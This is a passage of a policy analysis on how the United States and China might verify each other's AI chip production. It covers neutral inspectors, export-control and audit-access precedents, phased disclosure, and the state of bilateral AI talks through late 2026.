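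A trilateral arrangement and neutral inspectors work best together. A technical body could exchange letters with Taiwan's unofficial representative office, call the arrangement non-governmental, and refer to Taiwan by a name that Taipei dislikes but can accept. The inspectors would come from countries that both Beijing and Taipei had approved, and the technical body would give them immunity. They would count packages at TSMC's exits and report the same total to Washington and Beijing at the same time.

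Beijing would probably demand equal treatment. If Chinese nationals could not enter TSMC's plants, China would have good grounds for keeping Americans out of SMIC's. The United States might then have to accept neutral inspectors in China too, and its own experts could not judge SMIC's plants. That would matter because Washington starts out knowing less.

This combination still seems the most promising, because it is the only one that could give Beijing a credible count at the plants without Chinese officials entering them. Beijing would have to accept that Taipei can refuse an inspector, and Taipei would have to accept that Beijing will receive the results. The nuclear arrangement has never had to meet the second condition in this form, because the IAEA does not give Beijing detailed production figures for a strategic Taiwanese industry.

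## Terms that could make the exchange acceptable

Equal access to each other's plants would probably satisfy neither government, since each could argue that it had more to lose. Both governments nevertheless say they want reciprocity. In a November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026), spoke of respect, fairness and reciprocity. Negotiators would have to add terms that compensate each side for what it would lose under equal access.

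### How the United States has gained access to Chinese companies

American officials already visit some Chinese companies to check that they are using controlled American goods as promised. China's commerce ministry arranges these end-use checks, and by 2022 many were overdue. In February 2022 the US Commerce Department put 33 Chinese organisations on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for them to buy American goods. In October the department added 31 more, including YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory. It also said that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company would go on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it could move to the much stricter Entity List.

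Access soon improved. In December the department removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing checks, and 27 more in August 2023. But it moved YMTC to the Entity List that December because it thought the company might supply Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Cooperating with inspections could therefore get a company off the Unverified List without protecting it from the Entity List.

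The checks are still slow, a complaint made in the congressional letter quoted earlier. Avellar and Grunewald add that the department's records show what exporters have shipped over time, not what a site should hold today, so inspectors often have no inventory to check against. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the responsible bureau for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to close the bureau's resource gap.

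Audit inspections followed a similar course. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and China had denied it full access for more than a decade. A US law enacted in December 2020 would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, which put nearly 200 Chinese companies at risk. Chinese regulators signed an access agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two audit firms. That December, the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. It found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed.

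Beijing also limited what the inspectors could examine. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would put their future audits beyond the PCAOB's reach. China could similarly declare a sensitive fab to be a military site before a chip agreement took effect, so the two sides should settle the list of covered plants before either announces a date.

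China does not appear to have had comparable access in the United States. China's securities regulator said that the audit agreement lets either side inspect audit firms in the other's territory, but hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China, so the regulator has little to inspect. There is also no public record of Chinese officials routinely checking American factories for compliance with China's export controls.

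In both cases, Washington gained access after threatening to cut Chinese companies off from American goods or American investors. That threat would be weaker against SMIC and Huawei, which US sanctions already cover, so Washington would probably have to offer them something instead.

### Packaging totals before fab access

The two sides could start by exchanging annual totals of packaged AI chips and checking them at the exits of packaging plants. They could add die counts at the fabs later, and entry to the production areas last. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution recommended a similar approach to sharing information about AI incidents, "selective sharing" that starts with limited information instead of detailed rules on disclosure. At the same event, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis,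 who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI, partly because negotiators lacked the necessary data, some of which packaging totals would provide.

However, a country could stockpile dies during the first phase. The hypothetical fab in the earlier examples could hide 360,000 good dies in a year. Beijing would also immediately get much of what it wants, because packaging totals would cover most US-aligned output. Washington would still know little about stored dies or hidden fabs, and Beijing would have less reason to move to the second phase.

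Hashes could reduce this problem. From the first day, each fab would submit a monthly hash of its die count and yield, and it would reveal the figures when the second phase began. The hashes would prevent the fab from rewriting a year of records to fit what inspectors had since seen, though they would not prove that the original figures were true. If the agreement collapsed before the second phase, the other side would have learned nothing from the hashes.

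### Equal uncertainty instead of equal visits

A target of equal residual uncertainty would let China conduct many more inspections than the United States, about 45 for every American one in the earlier sampling example. Any US administration would find that ratio hard to defend to Congress or Taiwan.

The target would also reward exaggeration, because a government would get more inspections by claiming to know little about the other side's output. It would be better for the two governments to negotiate how much hidden production inspectors must be able to detect, and to base the number of checks on that. For example, China might accept a 95% chance of detecting 300,000 hidden B300-equivalents a year in US-aligned output of nine million, which would take 89 random checks. The United States might want the same chance of detecting 20,000 in Chinese output of 230,000, which would take 33.

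A ratio of less than three to one would be much easier to negotiate. But Beijing would have to accept that the US-aligned side could be hiding more production than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

### More American data for more Chinese access

Beijing might accept opening more of its sites if it received better data in return. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers could disclose monthly volumes for each product and their packaging bookings for the coming year. Beijing could check the totals against published accounts and use the bookings to spot a rapid expansion early.

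The data belong to private companies, however, and several of them are outside the United States. Huawei would benefit from knowing Nvidia's production plans, and investors could trade on them. Delaying disclosure by three months would make the figures less valuable to competitors, but US-aligned companies would make 2.25 million B300-equivalents in that time.

The exchange would partly answer a Chinese complaint about American chip controls. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) discusses a draft US rule that Washington withdrew in March. The draft would have made foreign buyers of large numbers of AI chips disclose their customers and business plans, which the article calls "largely one-way transparency". It also objects that American inspections of data centres abroad would challenge the host country's sovereignty and data security. Reciprocity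 would make the transparency two-way, but foreign officials would still enter Chinese plants.

Chinese officials are suspicious of tracking devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. A counter built in the United States would probably meet the same suspicion, even if it only counted packages.

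### Immunity for suppliers

China might value a US promise not to sanction suppliers discovered during inspections more than visits to TSMC. But Beijing could easily abuse a blanket promise by showing inspectors the smugglers it wanted to protect from sanctions.

American criminal law has a narrower version called use immunity. Prosecutors can still charge a witness who was forced to testify, but they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department could sanction a supplier only with evidence obtained independently of the inspection. The department could submit a hash of its existing files before each visit to prove later what evidence it already had.

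The department might then have to reveal intelligence sources to whoever judged the case. Congress could also impose its own sanctions, whatever the president had promised. Keeping inspectors away from serial numbers and purchase records would be simpler, but they would lose one of the main ways to detect undeclared machines.

### Relief from export controls

Chinese commentators already connect AI cooperation with export controls. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, says Washington contradicts itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, expects that when safety proposals also aim to preserve the American lead, Beijing will judge them partly by their competitive effects.

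Offering China more finished chips might achieve little, because Washington has been willing to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since January 2026. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users, sellers must identify the users, and the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, which lets Washington collect a 25% tariff. The paper cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s. That is about a million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei's total 2026 output.

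China has taken up little of this offer. Bessent said in November that it had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, according to a Reuters report carried by UDN. Tang and Tran report that Beijing approves some imports only if the buyer also buys Chinese chips. They warn that stricter monitoring conditions can give a country more reason to rely on its own chips.

Beijing would therefore probably prefer chipmaking tools or HBM. Either would increase the output that the agreement is supposed to limit or count. At eight stacks per chip, a million extra HBM stacks would let Huawei build up to 125,000 more chips.

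US policy is moving in the opposite direction. In November the Commerce Department tightened limits on AI chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies might rent. *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*, a UA.News article citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Congress planned to add further measures to December's defence bill, including tracking licensed chips and coordinating with allies on limits on chipmaking equipment.

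Temporary relief might be easier for Washington to offer, and China already makes some trade concessions this way. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States by two months, until 27 January 2027. Washington could similarly issue short-term export licences and renew them only if inspections had gone ahead. But a Chinese chipmaker could hardly plan a new production line around licences that might lapse after two months.

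### A joint inspectorate and limits on data

Neutral inspectors like those suggested for TSMC could also work in China, but the two governments disagree about the role of international bodies. China wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both governments might accept a small body that they create themselves, with staff from other countries.

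Some of the staff could be private auditors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accredited auditors for export checks, although no accreditation system exists yet. For chip plants, the inspectorate should choose and pay the auditors, because an auditor who depended on the plant for work might overlook a discrepancy. Each government would also need some of its own experts involved, or it might not believe a result that went against it.

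The inspectorate could keep detailed records to itself and give each government only the agreed totals, though those records would be a valuable target for spies. A rule against using inspection data for anything except verifying the agreement would help with visible breaches, such as a sanctions notice that cited the data, but would do little to stop an intelligence agency from using the data in secret.

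### What happens if one side leaves

The INF Treaty allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice. A similar period would give the other government time to respond, but at the rates used above, US-aligned companies would make 4.5 million B300-equivalents in those six months and Huawei would make 115,000. Inspectors would need access throughout the notice period, when the departing side would have the least reason to provide it. A government might also not give notice at all. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 without withdrawing, and inspections never resumed.

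Licences and inspections can end after a withdrawal, but each side keeps what it has learned. Negotiators could limit the damage by first exchanging information that soon loses its value. The estimates below of how long information keeps its value are rough judgements.

| Information | How long it helps a rival | When to disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly package counts | Months | First phase, after a delay |
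| Opening inventory | Until the stock is used up | First phase, because later counts depend on it |
| Yield | Until the process improves | Second phase, through a device that only confirms the declaration |
| Names of suppliers | Years | Only in a dispute, with immunity |
| Process recipes | Years | Never |

Leaving supplier records until later in the exchange would protect both sides, but it would delay the evidence Washington most needs about hidden production. If Washington insisted on seeing the records early, it would have to offer concessions as hard to reverse as the disclosure itself, and a two-month export licence would not be enough.

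### The US–China talks up to December 2026

None of these terms appears on the published agenda of the US–China talks on AI. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China confirmed plans for a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The first round took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident, according to Stan.

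In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and keeping them under human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the AI talks a "work in progress" with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

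Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

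UDN had reported that the next round would be on 27 November, but neither government appeared to have published results by early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that Trump and Xi would meet within days, for the fourth time that year.

Public accounts of these talks do not mention chip counts or factory inspections, though private discussions may have covered them. Even proposals to widen the agenda tend to concern AI models. For example, Abiri (2026) suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

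Holding the AI talks within the trade negotiations could help a chip agreement, because the same officials could offer relief from tariffs or export controls in return for access to plants. It also exposes the talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods. As a modest first step, the two sides could agree on what counts as an AI chip and when a plant has produced one, which would not require them to exchange production figures or admit inspectors.
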